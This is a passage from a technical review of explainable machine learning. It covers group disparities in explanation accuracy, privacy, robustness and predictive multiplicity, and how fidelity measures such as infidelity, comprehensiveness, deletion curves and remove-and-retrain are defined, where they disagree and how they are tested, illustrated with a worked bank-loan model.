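A gap of this kind can mislead an auditor who uses the surrogate to check the model for bias. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's difference in approval rates between two groups equals the model's difference plus the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Suppose the bank's model approves half of each group, while the surrogate approves 55% of one and 45% of the other. The auditor would see a ten-point disparity that the model does not have. Errors in the opposite direction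 could hide a real disparity.

Refitting LIME's local models with more weight on the cases they had got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but did not remove them. Balancing the groups before fitting decision-tree surrogates did not consistently narrow the gaps.

Later work extended these tests to text. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of male and female inputs using six attribution methods, five language models and seven measures of quality. Most of the inputs were sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words. Of 5,040 combinations, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would give about 5%. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered a small effect.

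The differences persisted when Dhaini and colleagues trained two of the models from scratch on balanced data, and they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to them. But the models' task in that test was to identify the gender in the sentence, so a method that explains one of the two answers, "male" or "female", better than the other would produce the same result without disadvantaging anyone. On this task, 85% of runs showed at least a small difference in how sensitive the explanations were to slight changes in the input, compared with 45% when the task was predicting reoffending, where gender mattered less.

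Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, tried to reduce such differences during training. They scored explanations of hate-speech classifiers by how well the highlighted words matched the words annotators had marked. For a standard model, the scores for the best and worst of eight target groups were 0.06 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the model to match the annotators' marks and to discard information about the targeted group reduced the difference to 0.03. For an older model, the paper gives a difference of 0.08, but the highest and lowest group scores in the same table are 0.11 apart. The scores measure plausibility, so they do not show whether the explanations became equally true to the model for all groups.

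### Privacy

Löfström and colleagues report that there is no well-defined way to measure privacy. Explanations can weaken the protection of sensitive information because they reveal more than the decision does, sometimes including information about the training data. The clearest case is an explanation by example, which may show an applicant another customer's file.

Summaries can also reveal individual records. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that 30% of ten earlier borrowers with the same marks defaulted. After one more borrower joins the group, the figure becomes 36%. Anyone who knows who joined can work out that this person defaulted, because three out of ten has become four out of eleven. If the bank rounds to the nearest quarter, both figures become 25% and the record stays private, but the applicant can no longer tell a default rate of 15% from one of 35%.

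Balagopalan and colleagues measured a related drawback of keeping a person's race or sex out of a model. Deleting that column is not enough, because on all four datasets the other features predicted minority group membership better than chance. So on two datasets they kept only features with no measurable information about the protected group.

For patients in intensive care, this left ten features. A model could barely predict sex from them, with an AUROC of 0.54. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5.) Models trained on the ten features lost little predictive power, still predicting death with an AUROC above 0.7, and the gaps in explanation accuracy between the sexes fell to 0.6 points or less. For law students, the remaining features were so uninformative that every model gave all students the same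 prediction, which made the models useless. These results concern group membership and don't show how much detail an explanation can give before it exposes someone's training record.

### Robustness

A model is robust if its predictions change little when the input changes slightly. One way to measure robustness is to make many small changes to an input and count how often the decision flips. Another is to find the smallest change that flips the decision, which many counterfactual methods also look for.

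When a small change in the input greatly changes a model's prediction, an accurate explanation has to change too. Suppose a £100 change in income moves a risk score from 0.2 to 0.8, and the baseline score is 0.1. By local accuracy, the Shapley values add up to the score minus the baseline, so their total rises from 0.1 to 0.7. If the values stayed the same, they would be wrong for at least one of the two incomes. Explanations can also be unstable when the prediction is stable, which is a fault of the explanation method.

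A counterfactual can also be true of the model but have no support in the data. For example, a loan model might approve incomes above £30,000 but, through a quirk of training, also approve those between £24,100 and £24,200. It would refuse an applicant who earns £24,000, and the smallest counterfactual would be a raise of £100. Nothing in the repayment records supports approval at that income, and a raise of £300 would lead to another refusal.

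Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, developed a test for such pockets. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the model's prediction changing along the way. To search for unjustified counterfactuals, they sampled points around each input and checked which could be linked to a training case in small steps.

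Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, with the highest share in data on reoffending. On one housing dataset, the share was 63% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 29% for a support vector classifier. Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs with the most unjustified counterfactuals around them. The methods usually produced justified counterfactuals. Between 63% and 100% of the results were justified, and on the reoffending data at least 94% were.

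Laugel and colleagues conclude that checking counterfactuals against the training data seems necessary for now. This conflicts with privacy, because whoever does the checking needs access to other people's records.

### Predictive multiplicity

Developers often have several models of about equal accuracy to choose from. Two models that are each wrong on 10 of 100 applicants can disagree on up to 20 of them. Such disagreement between similarly accurate models is called predictive multiplicity.

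Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability*, measured how often models with similar performance disagree about the same person, using nine credit datasets. For each dataset, automated software trained up to 20 models, and Cavus kept those whose AUROC was within 5% of the best. He then calculated, for each person, the share of the other models that disagreed with the best model's decision. This share averaged 6.2% for people with the more common outcome and 13.8% for those with the rarer one. Disagreement was close to zero where the models' average confidence was above 90%, but reached 50–80% near the decision threshold.

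Some of this disagreement comes from the tolerance, which admits somewhat worse models, with an AUROC up to 5% below the best. Cavus also describes the higher figure as a burden on minority subpopulations, but "minority" here means the rarer outcome, not a demographic group. Recalibrating the models reduced disagreement on most of the larger datasets and increased it on two small ones.

Cavus compared models' decisions, not their explanations, but models can also make all the same decisions for different reasons. Suppose the bank's records and the credit file always agree on whether an applicant has paid late. The bank's formula uses the larger of these two features, but it could then use either one alone without changing any real applicant's score. For the applicant with all three marks, though, the two features' Shapley values would change from 0.25 each to 0.5 for the feature the formula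 kept and 0 for the other. The counterfactual advice would also change, from clearing both records to clearing only the one the formula uses.

Each of the three explanations is accurate for its own model. An explanation of a refusal therefore describes only how the model the bank happened to deploy reached that result, and an equally good model might have refused the loan based on other factors or approved it. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know how many of the equally good models would also have refused the loan. The bank can calculate this with Cavus's measure, and his results suggest that it matters most for applicants near the threshold.

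## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

To check an explanation of an opaque model, researchers usually have to compare it with what the model does on other inputs, so they must first decide what the explanation means. Suppose the bank tells the applicant with all three marks that the reason for the refusal was "late payments at this bank". This could mean that the score would be lower without that mark, which is false because the late payments in the credit file would keep the score at 0.9. It could also mean that the mark is enough for a refusal by itself, which is true because that mark alone would bring the score to 0.6.

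*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sorts eight measures of fidelity by the claim each one tests. "Score" here means the model's score for the output being explained, which for a refused applicant is the risk score.

| Claim | Measure | Calculation | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attributions predict changes in the score | Infidelity | Average squared gap between predicted and actual changes | Lower |
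| | Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between predicted and actual changes | Higher |
| The output depends on the named features | Comprehensiveness | Fall in score after removing the named features | Higher |
| | Area over the perturbation curve | Average fall while removing features in order of rank | Higher |
| | Prediction gap on important features | Average change, up or down, after adding noise to the top features | Higher |
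| The named features are enough | Sufficiency | Fall in score after removing everything else | Lower |
| | Insertion curve | Average score while restoring features in order of rank | Higher |
| | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Average change, up or down, after adding noise to the other features | Lower |

In the loan calculations below, removing a feature sets it to 0, and a different baseline value could change the results.

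### Infidelity and faithfulness correlation

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity as a test of attributions. The researcher needs the model *f*, an input *x*, its attributions *φ* and a rule for altering the input at random. For each alteration *I*, the researcher multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in the score. Running the model on the altered input gives the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference:

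infidelity = average of (*I* · *φ* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])².

Zero is a perfect result. In the loan model, every removed feature changes by 1, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' attributions. The table compares the Shapley values (0.25, 0.25 and 0.3) with attributions that give zero to both late-payment features and 0.3 to high debt.

| Features removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by 0, 0, 0.3 |
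|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments at this bank | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Late payments in the credit file | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| High debt | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both late-payment features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Late payments at this bank, high debt | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Late payments in the credit file, high debt | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

If the researcher removes only one feature at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.042 and the other attributions have a perfect 0. Over all seven rows, the Shapley values do better, with 0.036 against 0.071. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the researcher reports which alterations were used to calculate it.

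Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some choice of alterations. Shapley values minimise infidelity when the researcher removes sets of features with a particular weighting, and the model's gradient minimises it for tiny changes to one feature at a time. If the only alteration replaces the whole input with the baseline, any attributions with the right total get a perfect score. On the loan model, attributing 0.8 to late payments at this bank and nothing to the other features would get a perfect score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that checking the total is trivial for methods that guarantee it by construction.

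Finding the attributions with the lowest infidelity for any fixed set of alterations is a least-squares regression problem. Yeh and colleagues used this to design new methods, including one for images that removes square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information while their neighbours remain. A method designed this way has an advantage in any comparison that uses the same alterations.

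Faithfulness correlation uses the same two quantities but ignores their scale. The researcher removes random sets of features, all the same size, and correlates the predicted falls with the actual ones. For the Shapley values of the loan model, the correlation is 1 with sets of one feature, although two of the three predictions are wrong by 0.25. With sets of two features it is −1, because the pair with the smallest predicted fall, the two late-payment features, has the largest actual fall. There are only three sets of each size here, and a model with more features would rarely give such extreme results, but the researcher still needs to report the size of the sets.

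### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Many explanations only list the important features, without numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, proposed two measures for such lists:

- comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the named features)
- sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(the named features alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the model's output depended on the named features. Sufficiency measures a gap, so a low value means that the named features alone nearly reproduce the original score. The table applies both measures to the applicant who scores 0.9.

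| Features named | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with them alone | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments at this bank | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| High debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Both late-payment features | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Late payments at this bank, high debt | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |

Of the two explanations that name a single feature, "high debt" is better by comprehensiveness and "late payments at this bank" is better by sufficiency. This is because the two late-payment features duplicate each other, so one alone reproduces much of the score, but removing one changes nothing while the other remains. Shanklin and colleagues point out that when a penalty applies if either of two factors is adverse, measuring the effect of changing one factor at a time attributes the penalty to neither.

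The two measures still favour different explanations when each explanation names two features. The two late-payment features have the highest comprehensiveness, but late payments at this bank and high debt have the lowest sufficiency gap, reproducing the score of 0.9 exactly. An applicant who read the second explanation and resolved both problems would still have late payments in the credit file, and the bank would refuse them again with a score of 0.6.

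An explanation that named all three features would get the best possible result on both measures, so comparisons are fair only between lists of the same length. When a method gives every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues take as many of the top words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. Alternatively, they average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also test a random ranking for comparison, because the size of the results depends on the model.

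In their test on film reviews, deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's score by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention weights (the weights the network gives to words when it combines them) and 0.058 for random words. Yet attention weights matched the words people had marked as evidence more closely than LIME did, so they were more plausible but less faithful by the deletion measure. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights had a sufficiency gap of 0.583. Comparing this with the 0.487 for random words shows that it is a poor result, since a smaller gap is better.

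The two prediction gaps in the first table are similar to these measures, but they add noise to features instead of deleting them, and they count a rise in the score as much as a fall. As a result, removing a feature that was holding the score down lowers comprehensiveness, but adding noise to it can increase the prediction gap.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how many features are counted as important. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) avoid this problem by testing the whole ranking. For the deletion curve, they remove pixels from an image in order of importance and plot the model's score after each step. A good ranking makes the score drop quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. For the insertion curve, they begin with a blurred image and restore pixels in the same order, so a large area is better.

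The next table does the same for the loan model, starting the insertion curve from the baseline applicant. The two late-payment features are interchangeable, so there are only three distinct orders.

| Order of importance | Scores during deletion | Area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, bank record, credit file | 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.60 |
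| Bank record, credit file, debt | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Bank record, debt, credit file | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 |

The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion, again because of the duplicate features. This order puts the second late-payment feature last, where it adds nothing during insertion but keeps the model's score up until the end of deletion. Both curves depend only on the order of the features, so attributions of 3, 2 and 1 get the same result as 100, 2 and 1.

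Petsiuk and colleagues recommend using these curves instead of comparing a heat map with a box people have drawn around the object. A model may recognise a car partly by the road under it. A heat map that highlights the road would then be correct but would score lower because the road is outside the box.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and tests the model on images close to it, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. This advantage shrinks as more of the image is deleted. The paper also found that sharply focused heat maps do better on deletion and spread-out ones do better on insertion, so a researcher who reports only one measure may be rewarding a particular style of heat map.

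### Remove-and-retrain

All the measures so far run the model on altered inputs, which are often out-of-distribution. The score may then fall because the input differs from the training data, even if the removed features were unimportant. This effect can be large. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the first model could not use it.

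They therefore proposed a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image, and rank the pixels in each.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and take the average.
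4. Repeat for other shares, and for a random ranking of the pixels.

Removing a good attribution method's top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy more than removing the random ranking's. On three image datasets, three common gradient-based methods failed to beat the random ranking. Two methods that combine attributions from many noisy copies of the image did much better. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, but this test hardly distinguished between methods.

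Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining on artificial data in which only four of the 16 features carried information. They deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy fell only after they had removed all 12.

The drawback, as in the retraining test of ReCalX, is that the new model may rely on different features from the original. In the calibration example, 85% of borrowers with high debt default and 15% of the rest do, so a new model that learns these rates can reach 85% accuracy. Without the debt feature, the best possible accuracy is 55%, but without either late-payment feature it is still 85%. Remove-and-retrain would therefore give a good score to an explanation of the bank's refusals that put debt first, although debt never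 changes the bank's decision. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) makes the general point that a retrained model's achievable accuracy depends on how much information about the outcome is left in the altered data.

Duplicate features cause problems here too. If the bank's records and the credit file always agree, a new model can do equally well without one of them, and accuracy may not fall until both are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and test several levels of removal, hoping to see a sudden drop in accuracy.

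Removing pixels can also create information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For instance, if a method always removes the outline of a bird, the model can recognize the bird from the shape of the hole.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) identifies another problem, caused by negative attributions. A feature can be evidence for the predicted class but still receive a negative attribution because it is stronger evidence for another class. Removing features from the highest attribution down leaves such features in place, and the retrained model learns to use them. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a correct attribution look like a bad one.

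Retraining is not always necessary. *F-Fidelity* (2024) suggests first measuring how the model's accuracy changes as more of the input is masked. If accuracy stays stable, as it does on many language tasks, simple removal measures are good enough. Image and time-series models tend to be more sensitive to masking, so they need a measure that accounts for out-of-distribution inputs.

### Surrogates and rules

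Researchers usually measure a surrogate's fidelity by how often it agrees with the original model on test inputs, as in the group comparisons by Balagopalan and colleagues. If both models give numerical scores, researchers can use the average squared difference instead. Neither measure uses the true outcomes, so a surrogate that copies a bad model exactly, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

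A surrogate's measured fidelity depends on the test inputs. The surrogate "refuse if there are late payments at this bank" agrees with the bank's model on six of the eight possible applicants, or 75%. It fails for the two whose late payments appear only in the credit file. If 2% of real applicants are like those two, its fidelity on real applications is 98%, even though it is wrong about all of that 2%. High fidelity can also be trivial. When a model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone has a fidelity of 95%.

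A single rule covers only the inputs that meet its condition, so the usual measure is its precision, the share of those inputs for which the model gives the rule's output. Over the eight possible applicants, "if there are late payments at this bank, refuse" has a precision of 100%. "If debt is high, refuse" has a precision of 75%, but the model refuses 75% of all eight applicants, so knowing that debt is high doesn't help predict a refusal.

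Like sufficiency, precision tests whether the named features are enough, but it varies the other features instead of removing them. It can also be applied to the decision instead of the score. At this bank, late payments guarantee a refusal whatever the other features are, although they leave a sufficiency gap of 0.3 in the score.

### Counterfactuals

To test a counterfactual, the researcher makes the suggested change and runs the model again. The counterfactual is valid if the output changes as predicted, and a method's score is the share of its counterfactuals that are valid. The advice to clear both late-payment records is valid, but the advice to clear only one of them, or only the debt, is not.

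Many counterfactual methods are also meant to find a small change. A simple check is to undo each part of the change in turn. Clearing all three marks is valid, but the model still approves the applicant when the change to debt is undone, so that part was unnecessary. If the applicant clears only the two late-payment records, undoing either change brings back the refusal, so both are needed. Showing that no other smaller change would work requires a search, which is much harder with features such as income that can take many values.

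A valid counterfactual can still be useless. If a model uses age, for example, a valid counterfactual might require someone to be ten years younger. Other counterfactuals are possible but have no support in the data, like the £100 raise into a narrow band of approved incomes. In tests by Laugel and colleagues on the reoffending data, an average of 27% of the counterfactuals sampled around each case were unjustified in this way.

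Laugel and colleagues also found a conflict between small changes and justified ones. On every dataset, a method that looks for the most confident prediction within a set distance gave justified counterfactuals at least as often as one that looks for the smallest change of any kind. They suggest that the first method's counterfactuals lie further from the original input and so are more likely to avoid the unsupported pockets. Some models, such as logistic regression, have no such pockets by design.

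These checks are a small part of what researchers measure for counterfactuals. Dembinsky and colleagues list a counterfactual-only review that covers 66 metrics and a similar review for rules that covers six.

### Cost and access

None of these measures requires access to the model's internal parameters, although some explanation methods do. Some measures need the model's scores, others need only its decisions, and others need the training data.

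| Measure | Computation | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fidelity, rule precision | One model run per test input | Decisions |
| Counterfactual validity | One run per counterfactual, plus the original | Decisions |
| Comprehensiveness, sufficiency | One run per list of features, plus the original | Scores |
| Infidelity, faithfulness correlation | One run per alteration, plus the original | Scores |
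| Deletion and insertion curves | One run per step | Scores |
| Remove-and-retrain | Several new models per method and share removed | Training data and training procedure |
| Support for a counterfactual in the data | Many runs around each counterfactual | Decisions and training data |

Remove-and-retrain requires by far the most computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at five levels of removal on three datasets, both removing and keeping the top pixels. This produced 540 altered datasets and, with five models for each, 2,700 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used the test only on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, because of the computation required.

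For an outside auditor, access to the model may matter more than computing time. If the bank discloses only whether it would approve an application, the auditor can still test rules, surrogates and counterfactuals. But comprehensiveness becomes a crude measure, because the auditor can see only whether removing a feature changes the decision. "High debt" and "late payments at this bank" would both get a comprehensiveness of zero, and the auditor would miss the 0.3 that debt adds to the score.

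## Why fidelity measures disagree and how they are tested

Different explanation methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, and 21 of them had run into such disagreements. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the attributions as numbers, because LIME coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. They considered two methods to disagree when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs.

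Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. The other four use the model's gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each feature changes slightly:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input
- gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value
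- Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the real one, and multiplies it by the difference between the two.

For a neural network that labelled defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning they ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP largely agreed on photographs divided into regions (rank correlation 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

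Practitioners had no good way to settle these conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer. Agreement would not have settled the matter either, because two methods may agree only because someone trained the model to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes the amount of disagreement a setting that developers can adjust during training.

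Like the methods they should decide between, fidelity measures conflict with each other, as the loan calculations showed. They also conflict when explanations are written in ordinary sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that, for one set of questions, two fidelity measures gave opposite results on 48% of the explanations, averaged over four language models, which is about as often as two coin flips would disagree.

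### How the baseline value changes the ranking

Deletion and insertion curves need a replacement for the removed pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used deletion to score more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed sharply when they varied only this replacement. In a larger comparison they tried 11 replacements, including zeros, the dataset's average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels from the same image. A researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a replacement that raises its score.

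The problem occurs even in models much simpler than neural networks, such as *f* = 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1.0. One way to disturb a feature is to set it to zero. Another is to add random noise between 0 and 1, which shifts it by 0.5 on average.

| Feature | Value | Change in output when set to zero | Change in output when shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| *b* | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

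With zeros, *b* matters most, and with noise, *a* does. Picard and colleagues prove that the best ranking for any linear model depends on the replacement in this way. With zeros, it follows each feature's weight times its value, as gradient × input and Integrated Gradients do. With noise, it follows the weights alone, as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. When Krishna and colleagues tested these four methods on the defendants' data, the methods in each pair consistently agreed with each other and disagreed with the other pair. At least part of the disagreement between methods therefore arises because the first pair measures how much a feature's present value adds to the output, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to the feature.

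Insertion gave much steadier rankings on the same classifier, but Picard and colleagues attribute this steadiness to a flaw in the measure. They measured how far each altered image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to real ones. An insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so any method that quickly makes the image look normal to the network scores well. The insertion rankings were also less steady on a second classifier, a vision transformer.

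### Attempts to find a better baseline

Picard and colleagues want the values that replace pixels to remove information without making the image unlike those the network was trained on. The standard replacements do better on one aim by doing worse on the other. With several of them, the classifier predicted object classes with high confidence even when the image contained only replacement values.

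An image generator could fill the gaps with realistic content, but it may restore the evidence the researcher removed. Suppose a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the researcher deletes the snow, the generator will probably paint in more snow, the model's score will stay high, and a correct explanation will look wrong.

Another proposal is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score. Its developers found that this gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found the rankings just as unstable when they included replacements that remove more information.

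Their own solution is an image optimised to bring the activity in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives almost no information. It removes more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data. But every model needs its own image, the researcher needs access to the model's internal activity, and the optimisation may not find the best image. Meeting both criteria also does not show that the resulting ranking of explanation methods is correct, because the criteria describe the altered images.

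Sarpong and Commey argue that baseline dependence is not a fault. Researchers use different baselines to answer different questions, so the result should change with the baseline. They see a problem only when the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the only valid one. Their argument fits the linear example, where both columns of the table are true. It fits photographs less well, because hardly anyone wants to know how a model's prediction compares with its prediction for grey squares in particular.

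### Planted features and synthetic data

A researcher who knows what a model relies on can check an explanation directly. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Bastings and colleagues that makes this possible by planting a shortcut in a text classifier's training data. For example, a researcher could add a made-up word to many reviews and label them all negative. After training, the researcher confirms that the model uses the word, such as by adding it to other reviews and checking that the prediction changes. A good attribution method should then rank the word among the most important in the review.

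The confirmation step makes this a test of fidelity and not just of plausibility. Sarpong and Commey add that the shortcut must resemble the kind of fault the developer is looking for. A single dominant word is also an easy case, because methods that disagree about duplicate or interacting features can all find it. The test can expose a bad method but may not show which of two passing methods is more faithful.

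Synthetic data offers more control, but the model may not have learned the formula that generated the data. When Wang and colleagues compared SHAP and LIME with known formulas, a mismatch could have come from the explanation or from the model. To test the explanation alone, researchers need to know how the model itself works, which usually means using a very simple model. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried this with generated images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* and found it of limited use, because the results did not carry over to more complex models and data.

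Knowing the model completely does not always give a single correct attribution either. The bank's formula is fully known, but it is still unclear whether each late-payment feature should get 0.25 or zero. Even the rule that an unused feature should get zero is open to dispute, since observational Shapley values break it. Synthetic tests are most convincing when everyone agrees on the answer in advance.

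### Randomising the model's weights

Another test, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, needs no correct answer to compare against. As Dembinsky and colleagues describe it, the researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the explanations before and after. An explanation that stays the same cannot reflect what the network learned. In a companion test, the researcher retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to Sarpong and Commey, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that keeps only positive signals, failed both.

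Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, as Sarpong and Commey point out. A method that returned new random noise each time would pass, because its maps before and after randomisation would have nothing in common. No one knows how much a correct explanation should change, so a larger change does not prove greater fidelity. If the researcher randomises only the upper layers, the lower ones still detect the same edges and textures, so part of the explanation may rightly stay the same. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a classifier and, citing published criticism of such top-down tests, treats the result only as a supplement to other evidence.

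The result of a randomisation test can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier that produces its own importance map. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was 0.963, which suggests that it had hardly changed. But the areas that the two maps ranked as the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 10.9%, when chance would give 10%, and the maps' rank correlation was negative.

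For example, the attributions 10, 11 and 12 have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with 12, 11 and 10, although the order is reversed. Cosine similarity is high whenever all the values are positive and of similar size, as they are in a smooth map.

Other similarity measures can also mislead. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that the edge directions in LIME and KernelSHAP maps before and after randomisation had a correlation of about 0.86, while the pixel rankings had little in common. Both methods divide the image into regions before querying the model, so the outlines of the regions remain whatever the model has learned. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, avoids one common form of rank correlation because most of its attributions are almost zero, which would inflate the correlation. A claim that a method passed the test therefore means little unless it is reported with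 the similarity measure used, and preferably with results from two.

### Testing the measures themselves

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed methods from psychology, where researchers check whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they trust it. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) uses two of the same checks and gives the reason for them: a measure cannot be valid unless it is reliable, although a reliable measure may still be invalid. There are three checks in all:

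- **Across images:** each image ranks the explanation methods by their scores, and the rankings should agree.
- **Across explanation methods:** images that score high with one method should score high with the others.
- **Across measures:** different fidelity measures should give correlated scores to the same explanations.

Sarpong and Commey report that several popular measures correlated only weakly with each other in the work of Tomsett and colleagues. But none of the checks is decisive. One explanation method may be better than another on some images but not on others, in which case a perfect measure would rank them differently from image to image. Two measures may correlate weakly because one of them is bad or because they measure different things. And a measure can give steady rankings for the wrong reason, as the insertion results of Picard and colleagues show.

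Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, aim to test validity more directly. They define a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. They pair explanations from real methods with random ones, so that the better explanation in each pair is known. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than other measures on this test, but adds that both suffer from out-of-distribution inputs.

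The test assumes that a real method's explanations are better than random ones. That is plausible for text, but in the remove-and-retrain experiments on photographs, three common gradient-based methods did no better than a random ranking. Telling a good explanation from a random one is also much easier than choosing between two good ones, which is what a practitioner with conflicting explanations needs to do.

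### What the impossibility theorems prove

Even a perfect measure could not make an attribution answer every question about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider questions about small changes near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant. They study methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** another name for local accuracy, meaning that the attributions add up to the change from the baseline output.
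- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each attribution depends only on that feature's function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

A feature's attribution alone does not show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the model's score. Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone, with higher scores for better applicants. Both give 0.2 at a baseline income of £20,000 and 0.6 at £40,000. At the first bank, the score rises steadily with income. At the second, it reaches 0.7 at £35,000 and then falls. For an applicant who earns £40,000, any complete method gives income an attribution of 0.4 at both banks, but a small raise would help the applicant at the first bank and hurt them at the second.

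Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any number of features and for any pair of local behaviours. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave one way near the input and another way further off.

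Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition. The loan model, whose features are all 0 or 1, fails the first.

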